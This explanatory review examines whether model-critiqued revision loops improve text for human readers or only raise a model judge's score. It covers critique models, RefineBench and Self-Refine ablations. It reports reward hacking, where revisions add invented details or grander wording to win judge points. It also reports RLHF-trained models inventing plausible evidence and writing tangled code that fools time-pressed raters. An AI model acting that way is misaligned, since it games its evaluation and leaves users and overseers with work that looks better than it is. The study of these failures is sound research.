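# Self-refinement from model-written feedback: does revision serve human preferences or the judge's?

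## The revision loop and two ways to score it

Self-refinement is a way to improve a large language model's writing without retraining the model, which is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model writes a draft, a model (often the same one) comments on it, and a model uses the comments to rewrite it. The cycle can run once or many times. Developers use self-refinement on summaries, essays, web pages and computer code, and some train new models on the revised texts. To find out whether the revisions help, they often have a model score them. The score usually rises, but it takes separate evidence to show whether people who read both versions would also choose the later one.

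### One pass through the loop

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. At the end, the narrator thanks him as "Minecraft Steve", a player character in the video game.

The draft places the story in a medieval kingdom, calls the king good and active, and adds that the narrator is a child who has always wondered why the king is so different. The one-sentence critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision places the kingdom in Minecraft and keeps the rest almost word for word. It keeps the remarks about the king's character and the narrator's curiosity, which have little to do with the setting and which the critique did not mention.

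The generator is the model that writes the first draft. The judge is the model that scores a text, critiques it, or does both. A critique is a written comment on a flaw in the text or on how to improve it. The reviser rewrites the draft. It produces a critique-based revision, which Saunders and colleagues call conditional refinement, when it is given the critique, and a direct revision when it is told only to improve the draft.

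After a revision, a person or a model can choose between the old and new versions. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) skips this choice and returns the last version. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) has the same model write the revision and then compare it with the old version, because a revision isn't guaranteed to be an improvement.

The loop then repeats, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge finds nothing more to fix. Anthropic's documentation page *Define outcomes* describes a commercial version that uses both rules. The user supplies a rubric (a list of criteria), and a grader checks the work against it and explains what passed and what failed. The model revises until the work passes or the rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most). Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, apply this version to a research brief with citations, where the grader opens every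 web address and checks every quotation.

### Who fills the roles, and why a model gives the feedback

One model can fill every role in the loop, with only the prompt changing between roles. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this arrangement from cross-model correction, in which a different model writes the feedback or the rewrite. Some systems fall between the two. The grader in Anthropic's product works in a separate context window, so it does not read the writer's earlier reasoning. An Anthropic engineer who described a web-design system in 2026 used Claude as both generator and judge but kept the two separate, because making a standalone judge sceptical proved easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

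People can step in at any point in the loop. For example, a user might complain that a summary is too long and have the model shorten it, or an editor might choose between two versions. Saunders and colleagues wanted model-written critiques mainly to help human readers evaluate answers that are hard to check unaided.

Cost is the plainest reason for leaving people out. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one preference label, a single verdict on which of two texts is better, cost 67 cents from a human annotator and 6 cents from a model. The gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 2026 prices of about a dollar or more for a human label and under a cent for a model's. These prices cover only the verdict, and a written critique takes a person longer. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) points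 out that people are also slow and disagree with one another, and recommends that models do the continuous scoring while people audit samples.

A good critique could also let people supervise work that they could not evaluate alone, because confirming a reported bug takes less skill than finding one.

As a rule of thumb, the textbook also describes model-written preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". A model's verdicts vary less than those of a crowd of annotators, but its errors tend to go in the same direction, so collecting more verdicts does not average them away. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short guide for developers, recommends the loop when the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the response. Demonstrating improvement requires a score, which can come from the judge or from people.

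### The judge's score and the human score

Let $J$ be the judge's score for a text, and let $H$ be the average score from human raters who apply the same criteria on the same scale. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, set up an experiment on college application essays in this way. The model judge and the human raters worked from one rubric with four items (conventions, depth, details and style), scored each from 1 to 10, and then gave an overall mark. Because the rubric is the same, a gap between the two scores cannot come from asking the model and the people different questions. Write the gap as $B$:

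$$J = H + B$$

$B$ is the judge-only part, the part of the judge's score that the human raters do not share. The equation is a definition and holds whatever the numbers are. It becomes useful when a revision replaces a draft, because the changes add up in the same way:

$$\Delta J = \Delta H + \Delta B$$

Harm comes from revisions that raise $B$. A judge that overrates every text by one point does no harm here, because the extra point is in both scores and cancels out.

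Work on reward models, which are models trained to predict human preference, has split scores like this before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) writes a reward as true utility plus an error term, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the difference between proxy and true reward the reward gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works through a toy case in which the error is independent noise. Selecting texts with a high $J$ then still raises $H$ on average, only by less than the score suggests. The share of the gain that is real is

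$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

or one half if the two parts vary equally. That would be fairly good news for self-refinement, but independence is a lot to assume in a revision loop. The critique tells the reviser what would raise $J$, and the reviser can act on it whether or not any human rater cares.

### Four things that can happen to a summary

The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 10. Each row after the first is a different possible revision of the Minecraft summary.

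| Version | J | H | B | Change in J | Change in H | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 | 5 | 1 | | | |
| Adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft | 8 | 7 | 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Swaps plain words for grander ones | 8 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Adds a torchlit castle that the story never mentions | 8 | 4 | 4 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Cuts the remarks on the king's character and the narrator | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

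Adding Minecraft fixes a real omission, and the judge and raters agree that it does. The grander wording raises the judge's score by two points but doesn't raise the raters' scores. Adding the castle is worse. It reads well and also gains two points from the judge, but raters who know the story mark it down because the castle is made up. Cutting the stray remarks improves the summary of the setting but doesn't change the judge's score, so a developer who watches only $J$ would see no reason to keep the cut.

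Three of these revisions have exactly the same $J$. No amount of staring at the judge's score will separate them.

Real revisions mix these cases, and averages can hide the mixture. If 50 of 100 revisions gain two points with raters and the other 50 lose two, the mean change in $H$ is zero, the same as if no score had changed.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the score being optimised rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. The grander wording and the torchlit castle are both examples. Reward hacking doesn't require cunning, despite its name, because a reviser can cause it just by following a bad critique.

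*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward and a true reward as "hackable" if they rank some two courses of action in opposite orders. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values every clean room equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

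This definition requires the true reward to fall, so the castle meets it but the grander wording does not. Pan and colleagues applied the idea to revision loops, which change the text without training the model, and they also count cases where quality stagnates. That seems right for revision, because every round costs money and a developer who sees $J$ rise will believe the spending improved the text.

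*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as a proxy lying far above the true reward. This definition fits the revision loop less well, because a judge that overrates everything would qualify before any revision. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour but loses that correlation under optimisation. Applied to the loop, this means that even if a judge agrees with people on first drafts, it may not agree with them on fifth revisions.

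### Ratings, win rates and blind comparison

Raters can score each text by itself on a scale, as in the essay experiment, or they can read two texts and pick the better one. Comparisons yield a win rate, the share in which raters prefer one text to the other, and 50% means no overall preference. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If a revision wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 25, its win rate is 45% when ties count as failures, 57.5% when each tie counts as half a win, and 60% when the analyst drops them. For comparisons, the difference between the judge's win rate and the human one takes the place of $\Delta B$.

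A win rate does not measure how much better the winner is, and it can disagree with the average rating. If revision improves 70% of texts by one point and damages the other 30% by four, the win rate is 70% but the average rating falls by half a point. For a tool that people use every day, the damaged 30% may matter more. Model judges can also contradict themselves by preferring one text in a comparison but rating the other higher, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses consistency between the two formats as one test of a judge.

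Raters should not know which text is the revision, because they will expect it to be better. Madaan and colleagues therefore ran blind comparisons for tasks that had no automatic measure, and also used GPT-4, then a leading model, as a stand-in for human preference. Pan and colleagues went further by shuffling all the essays, assigning three raters to each, and making sure that no rater saw two versions of the same essay. Model judges also need precautions, since the order or length of the two texts can bias the result. *Refine-n-Judge* swaps the positions and penalises long answers.

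Scores from small panels are noisy. If individual ratings of one essay have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (again an invented figure), the average of three ratings has a standard error of about 0.9, and the difference between a draft's average and its revision's has a standard error of about 1.2. A one-point gain on a single essay could therefore easily be due to chance. Over a hundred essays, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.12, so an average gain of one point would be clear.

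### Whose preference counts

$H$ depends on who does the rating. A hurried user who has not read the story cannot notice that the summary leaves out Minecraft and might give the draft an 8, while a careful reader gives it a 5. If the judge also gives it an 8, $B$ is zero when measured against the hurried user's score and three against the careful reader's.

Studies rely on very different people for human judgments. Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but may have little reason to check facts. Pan and colleagues hired native English speakers with a humanities background, tested them on essays of known quality and paid them $25 an hour. The Anthropic engineer tuned the web-design judge to their own taste. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard for checking a model's ratings in areas such as safety assessment and mental health.

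Even experts are inconsistent, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* warns against treating human annotation as an absolute gold standard. A large $B$ is therefore not always the judge's fault, since the judge can catch an error that the raters missed. Saunders and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which evaluators do not check carefully and a model learns to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. A high $H$ from inattentive raters would not reveal those flaws.

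### What to compare a revision with

Comparing the final revision with the first draft is too easy a test. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counts one model call for the draft and two for each round of critique and rewriting, for a total of seven after three rounds. If the final revision is better than the draft, the critiques may have helped, or the extra computation may have helped by itself.

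A direct revision gives the same reviser the same draft and the same number of attempts, but no feedback. Any advantage the critique-based revision has over it comes from the critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a design of this kind. It starts with a text that a model has already improved once without feedback, then makes two separate second revisions of it, one with feedback and one without, so that both results have had the same number of steps.

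Comparing a revision with a fresh sample, a new draft written from the original prompt without the old one, tests whether revising beats starting over. This comparison matters most when a system revises only the drafts that scored badly, because some of those were just unlucky and a new attempt would do better on average without any critique. For mathematics problems, Mirzaei proposes spending the seven calls on seven independent attempts and taking the most common answer. Summaries have no most common answer, so the judge is needed again to pick the best of the seven, which is best-of-n selection.

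The initial draft must also be a fair baseline. Kamoi and colleagues call for the "best-possible" initial response, written with all the information and instructions that the later steps will have. If the critique prompt includes a check that the summary names the true setting, but the drafting prompt doesn't mention this requirement, the revision's gain comes from an instruction that could have gone into the first prompt.

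Suppose human raters give the draft 5.0, a direct revision 6.2, the best of seven fresh samples 6.4, and the critique-based revision 6.5. The critique-based revision gains 1.5 points over the draft, but the critique accounts for 0.3 of that, because a direct revision gains 1.2. Choosing the best of seven fresh samples gains 1.4, which is 0.1 less than the critique-based revision.

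## Whether model-written critiques find real flaws

Following a critique improves a draft only if the critique describes a real flaw. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries and had people check its critiques.

### Training a model to criticise summaries

The Minecraft example comes from their dataset, which has over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. Each question asks for a summary of one aspect of the text, such as its setting. People wrote worked examples of several linked tasks, and a single model learned all the tasks.

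| Task | The model sees | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A question about a text | A summary |
| Critiqueability | The question and a summary | Yes or no: does the summary contain flaws? |
| Critique | The question and a summary | A description of a flaw |
| Helpfulness | The question, a summary and a critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |

The same model also learned to rewrite summaries, with and without a critique. Training one model on all the tasks makes them comparable. If separate models wrote the summaries and criticised them, a poor critique might only mean that the critic was the weaker model.

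For the yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues turned the probabilities behind the model's answer into a score:

$$\text{critiqueability}=\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}$$

A loop needs a score like this because the model writes a critique whenever prompted, even if the summary is perfect.

Human raters then judged critiques from five models of increasing capability. The larger models wrote helpful critiques more often. This held even when each model criticised its own summaries, although better models leave less to criticise. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the worst models to over 30% for the best.

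On summaries with known flaws, human critiques were still helpful substantially more often than those of the best model. Critiques improved less consistently with model size on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program can check every critique, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the improvement was a fundamental trend.

### Flaws that affect the score but not the critique

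A model may be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways of getting a summary out of the model:

- **G (generator):** the model writes one summary.
- **D (discriminator):** the model writes two summaries, and the critiqueability score picks the better one.
- **C (critique):** the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each criticism is, and the summary with the less serious one wins.

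Win rates against an ordinary summary put all of these on one scale. G scores one half by definition. Even a perfect chooser can score only three quarters, because the ordinary summary it has to beat is one of the same two. Half the time it is the very summary that the chooser picked, which counts as a tie, and half the time it is the worse one:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac34$$

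The differences between G, D and C are called the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. D and C both beat G, except on tasks that the models could not do at all, so the scores and the critiques both contain information about quality. On summaries, D also beat C, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. The model's yes-or-no judgement therefore reflected flaws that its critiques did not mention. C did worse than D even though a person throws out the bad critiques, which lets the model offer ones it has little confidence in.

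Saunders and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, that the model may have learned to recognise the writing style of particular people in its training data whose summaries tended to have flaws. It could then mark a summary down without detecting anything wrong in it. On the artificial tasks, discrimination (D) beat critique (C) on a logic puzzle, but C beat D on addition and reading comprehension.

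Either way, the practical problem for a revision loop is that the judge can give a draft a low score for a reason that is never passed to the reviser.

### What raters miss without help

Saunders and colleagues also used the critiques to help people find flaws. They asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some summaries came from the model, some from a person doing the task honestly, and some from a person who had deliberately planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Half the raters worked alone, and half saw eight model-written critiques next to the summary. Raters had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

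Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the critiques (each figure has an error of about 5 points). In the model's own summaries, raters found something wrong in 54% of cases when working alone and 78% with critiques. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Raters who see eight model-written critiques might agree with a few that are wrong. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted the flaws to judge the critiques the raters wrote. They considered 71% valid when the raters had the model's help and 73% when they did not. Because raters with help wrote more critiques, the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

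That is fairly reassuring, but the check covered the misleading summaries, while the ratings fell for the model's own summaries. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, and Saunders and colleagues thought some of the extra critiques were nitpicks, so part of the 0.7-point fall may reflect complaints that few readers would care about. Even with help, the raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

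Still, people working alone clearly miss real flaws. A judge that rated the model's summaries exactly as the raters with critiques did would have a $B$ of −0.7 against the raters without critiques, so it would look too harsh.

Revisions make the problem worse. If a revision fixes a flaw that the human raters never noticed, the judge's score $J$ rises and the raters' score $H$ stays flat. The same happens when a reviser swaps plain words for grander ones, so only someone who checks the text against the source can tell a repair from reward hacking.

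### Critics for code

By 2024 model critics had outperformed paid human reviewers on at least one task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on code. Most of its training examples were ChatGPT answers in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug and were asked to make sure that an existing critic missed it at least one time in three. The people who later rated the critiques could check them against these descriptions.

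CriticGPT and a suitably prompted ordinary ChatGPT model both caught many more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on a typical review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also think some people could surely beat the models.

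Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT made by itself. These errors were typically easier for people to spot, since a human rater had already caught each one. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless".

But CriticGPT also reports bugs that do not exist. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

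$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

Raising $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more invented ones and more nitpicks. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, often because they deleted some of its comments. An automatic loop has no person to remove invented bugs, so the reviser may try to fix bugs that don't exist.

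### More convincing without being more correct

If raters miss flaws, training a model on their judgements may also teach it to hide its flaws, as Saunders and colleagues warned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat models, trains a reward model on human judgements of a model's outputs, then trains the language model to write what the reward model scores highly.

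Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had the story but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. On a programming task, experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

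Both tasks have an answer key, so Wen and colleagues could count the raters' mistakes. They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from judgements of this task and once with a general reward model built from people's preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly rely on a few simple tests. In the table, an "accepted" wrong output is one that raters thought was correct.

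| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

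The trained reading model invented evidence that sounded more plausible, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests, which the code passed. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the rater had written, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full test suite and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

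Wen and colleagues present this as the result of ordinary training, which is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. In roughly 87% of cases, this was too little to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so the reward could not depend on whether the answer was right. Under these conditions, the reading model could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

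Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall. Flat accuracy with a rising reward would still count under the broader definition that Pan and colleagues use for revision loops.

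Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check long texts either. That may be so, but they don't mention it in their paper. The programming task is less clear. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may be why the code became so dense. Nobody has rerun that task without these limits, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters.

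This criticism weakens the claim about RLHF more than it weakens the figures on the raters. Whatever went wrong in training, people still accepted many wrong outputs. Even before RLHF, they accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers on the reading task and 30% of the wrong programs. The three-minute limit was harsh, but plenty of human preference data comes from people who spend less time.

The programming task also shows why agreement with raters is a poor guarantee of a good judge. A judge that copied the raters' shortcuts would agree with them more closely than one that judged correctness accurately. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward, almost as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63), but at only 0.49 with actual correctness.

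### Whether the difficulty lies in finding the flaw

A self-refinement loop can fail because the critique misses the flaw or because the reviser can't fix it. On problems with a known answer, researchers can distinguish these causes by telling the model when its answer is wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the leading models of the time could correct their own answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program with the answer key stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

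| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds alone | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key was used only to keep correct answers and send wrong ones back for another try, without explaining the mistakes, but this was enough to turn every loss into a gain. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more mathematics answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The multiple-choice gains somewhat overstate the models' ability to correct mistakes, because once an option is known to be wrong, even a guess among the others has a better chance of being right.

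On the mathematics problems, having several copies of a model criticise one another was less accurate than taking the most common of several independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also found that an apparent success of self-refinement came from a weak first prompt. The task, taken from Madaan and colleagues, was to write a text that used a given list of concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

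Newer models also show this pattern. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of the Self-Refine method on puzzles and competition mathematics. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before they answer. It rose slightly for GPT-4o, from 34% to 36%. The worst result was for DeepSeek-R1 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Revision corrected 5% of its answers and made 38% wrong that had been right.

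Wan and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which earlier self-correction methods fail. In their method, the model restates the problem and its constraints before trying again, without a critique of its first answer. This raised the average score for each of the four models in that comparison, including DeepSeek-R1 (to 72%).

### RefineBench

Most writing, unlike a puzzle, has no single right answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a test that includes essays and legal questions as well as mathematics. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and include essay questions from Korean university entrance material and the California bar exam. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Models wrote most of the criteria from a reference answer, and the researchers then corrected them. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample and found 96% of the criteria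 appropriate.

A model writes an answer and can then revise it up to four times. GPT-4.1 grades each version against the checklist. In self-refinement, the model is told only that it may improve its answer, and it decides when to stop. In guided refinement, it is also told which criteria the last version failed. The figures below are the percentages of answers that met every criterion, for 9 of the 34 models.

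| Model | First answer | Self-refinement, fifth version | Guided refinement, fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

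The largest gain from self-refinement among the 34 models was 2.6 points, and many models got slightly worse. The strongest models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a model that still left 70% of its answers incomplete had plenty of room to improve.

Under the all-or-nothing score, a revision that goes from meeting five criteria to meeting eight gets no credit. An answer that has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria meets all ten only 35% of the time. Law was an exception to the flat results, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0.

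Many models also ended self-refinement while most of their answers were still incomplete, on average around the third or fourth version. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 70% less reasoning after its first answer, and by the third version it was mainly confirming that its existing solution was coherent.

Most of the larger models came close to a perfect score with guidance, so they could usually fix a flaw once they knew about it. The smallest models could not, so finding the flaw is only part of their difficulty. GPT-5's first answers were among the best, but, unusually, it responded less well to guidance than many models that started far behind it.

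Guided refinement is an easy test, though, because the feedback comes from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 uses for marking. A reviser could get full marks by adding one sentence for each missing item, even if the essay then read worse, and no human raters compared the versions.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models only half of the checklist. The models addressed the criteria they were given but still struggled with the rest.

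In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the whole checklist but not told which criteria its answer had failed. It scored 75.8%, compared with 31.3% on its own and 94.7% with full guidance. The checklist therefore added about 45 points, and identifying the failed criteria added another 19. Some of the 45 points may come from hints, since criteria built from a reference answer can give away part of its content. A critic without a checklist has to work out both what a good answer should contain and where the current one falls short.

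## What a critique adds to a plain rewrite

A valid critique is worth generating only if the reviser does better with it than without it. The main tests of Self-Refine, the best-known revision loop, don't show whether the critique helps in this way, because they compare the revised answer only with a one-step answer.

### How Self-Refine works

Madaan and colleagues built the loop from a single model $M$ and three prompts, with no training. For a task $x$, it runs as follows (the sign $\|$ means that one text follows another in the prompt):

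1. The model writes a draft: $y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$.
2. The model reads the task and its latest version and writes feedback: $fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$.
3. The loop stops if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if the rounds have run out (four at most).
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the text with every earlier version and comment in view, and goes back to step 2:

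$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Each prompt contains worked examples. In the feedback examples, the comments refer to a particular phrase and propose a concrete change. For example, when a program adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, the feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the rewrite then uses.

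The feedback prompts also include the researchers' criteria for a good answer. One task is to invent an acronym for a title, such as RADAR for "Radio Detecting and Ranging". The feedback rates each acronym on how easy it is to pronounce and spell, how well it fits the title and whether it has pleasant associations. A model that revises without feedback may never see these criteria, so part of the apparent benefit of a critique could come from better instructions, as Huang and colleagues found on the concept-list task.

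Madaan and colleagues tried seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all leading models in early 2023. The share of programs the models sped up rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after one revision and to 28.8% after three, so most of the improvement came in the first round. Feedback and revision barely improved results on school mathematics, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good.

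### The blind comparison

For three of the tasks, the researchers themselves compared the output of Self-Refine with what the same model wrote in one step. They saw 150 examples per task and picked the text that better followed the task instruction, without knowing which method had produced which text.

| Task | Self-Refine preferred | One-step output preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
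| Turning a positive review negative, or the reverse | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Acronyms | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% |
| Replies in a conversation | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% |

These margins are too wide to be due to chance. Self-Refine did not win a majority of the acronym or conversation comparisons outright, but if each tie counts as half a win, its win rates are 77%, 66% and 64%.

Hiding the labels does not hide the style, though, and people who developed a method probably know what its output looks like. In the review task, for example, GPT-4 first turned "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" into a review that called the food atrocious. Its feedback was that this review was already very negative but should be more so, and the next version called the food abysmal and a nightmare to taste. A judge asked which text better follows an instruction to be very negative will probably pick the second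 one, but that doesn't show that anyone would rather read it.

Madaan and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose between the texts, and report what they call a high correlation with the human choices, at 82% for reviews, 68% for acronyms and 71% for conversation. If these figures are rates of agreement, GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed on nearly a third of the acronym pairs. The judge-only part depends on which way the disagreements went, which an agreement rate doesn't show. With disagreement on 29% of the conversation pairs, GPT-4's win rate for the revisions could equal the human one or differ from it by up to 29 points.

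For acronyms in particular, there is reason to expect GPT-4 to favor the revisions, because its judging prompt lists criteria that the feedback had already used to guide them: pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation.

### Self-Refine without the feedback

None of this separates the effect of the critique from the effect of rewriting. But Madaan and colleagues ran one version of the loop in which the model could revise repeatedly without feedback, and another in which it received only generic feedback, such as a request to make the code more efficient.

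| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing a review, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Programs give the clearest test because a computer can time them. ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9%. Revising without feedback added 0.9 points, and revising with specific feedback added 3.6. The 2.7-point difference would mean that feedback produced three quarters of the gain, but it is suggestive at best, because the test set has only 1,000 programs and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

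The zero for reviews is odd, because ChatGPT can write a negative review in one step and a plain request to improve it shouldn't ruin every result. The zero may be due more to a prompt that didn't work than to the value of a critique.

In a further test, human judges compared one Self-Refine output with four separate ChatGPT samples and preferred it to all four. A fifth sample of the same quality would beat the other four only one time in five, so the result is good evidence that revising works better than starting over on these tasks. But a rewrite without a critique might have passed the same test, since it also starts from the draft.

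Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 successful and 35 failed cases from the programming and mathematics tasks. Bad feedback caused nearly all the failures. In 61% of them, the feedback included an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misidentified where the error was. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. This fits the evidence that models have more trouble finding flaws than fixing them.

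The successes are harder to explain by the critiques alone. In a third of them, the feedback was partly wrong and the revision fixed the problem anyway. A similar check on conversation replies found that the reviser often did well despite bad feedback and sometimes ignored good feedback. If a rewrite can succeed despite a wrong comment, some of the improvement must come from rewriting itself.

### Human feedback on Reddit summaries

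Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, ran the comparison that Self-Refine's human evaluation lacked. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarised Reddit posts. Paid annotators then wrote a comment on each summary's most important shortcoming, such as a missing fact, an error or a lack of coherence.

The same model then revised the summaries in three ways. In the first, it received only an instruction to improve the summary. In the second, it also received the annotator's comment. In the third, it wrote five revisions using the comment and picked one by estimating how likely each was to have taken the comment into account. Human evaluators ranked the revisions alongside the initial summaries, and crowd workers checked whether each revision had addressed the comment's main point.

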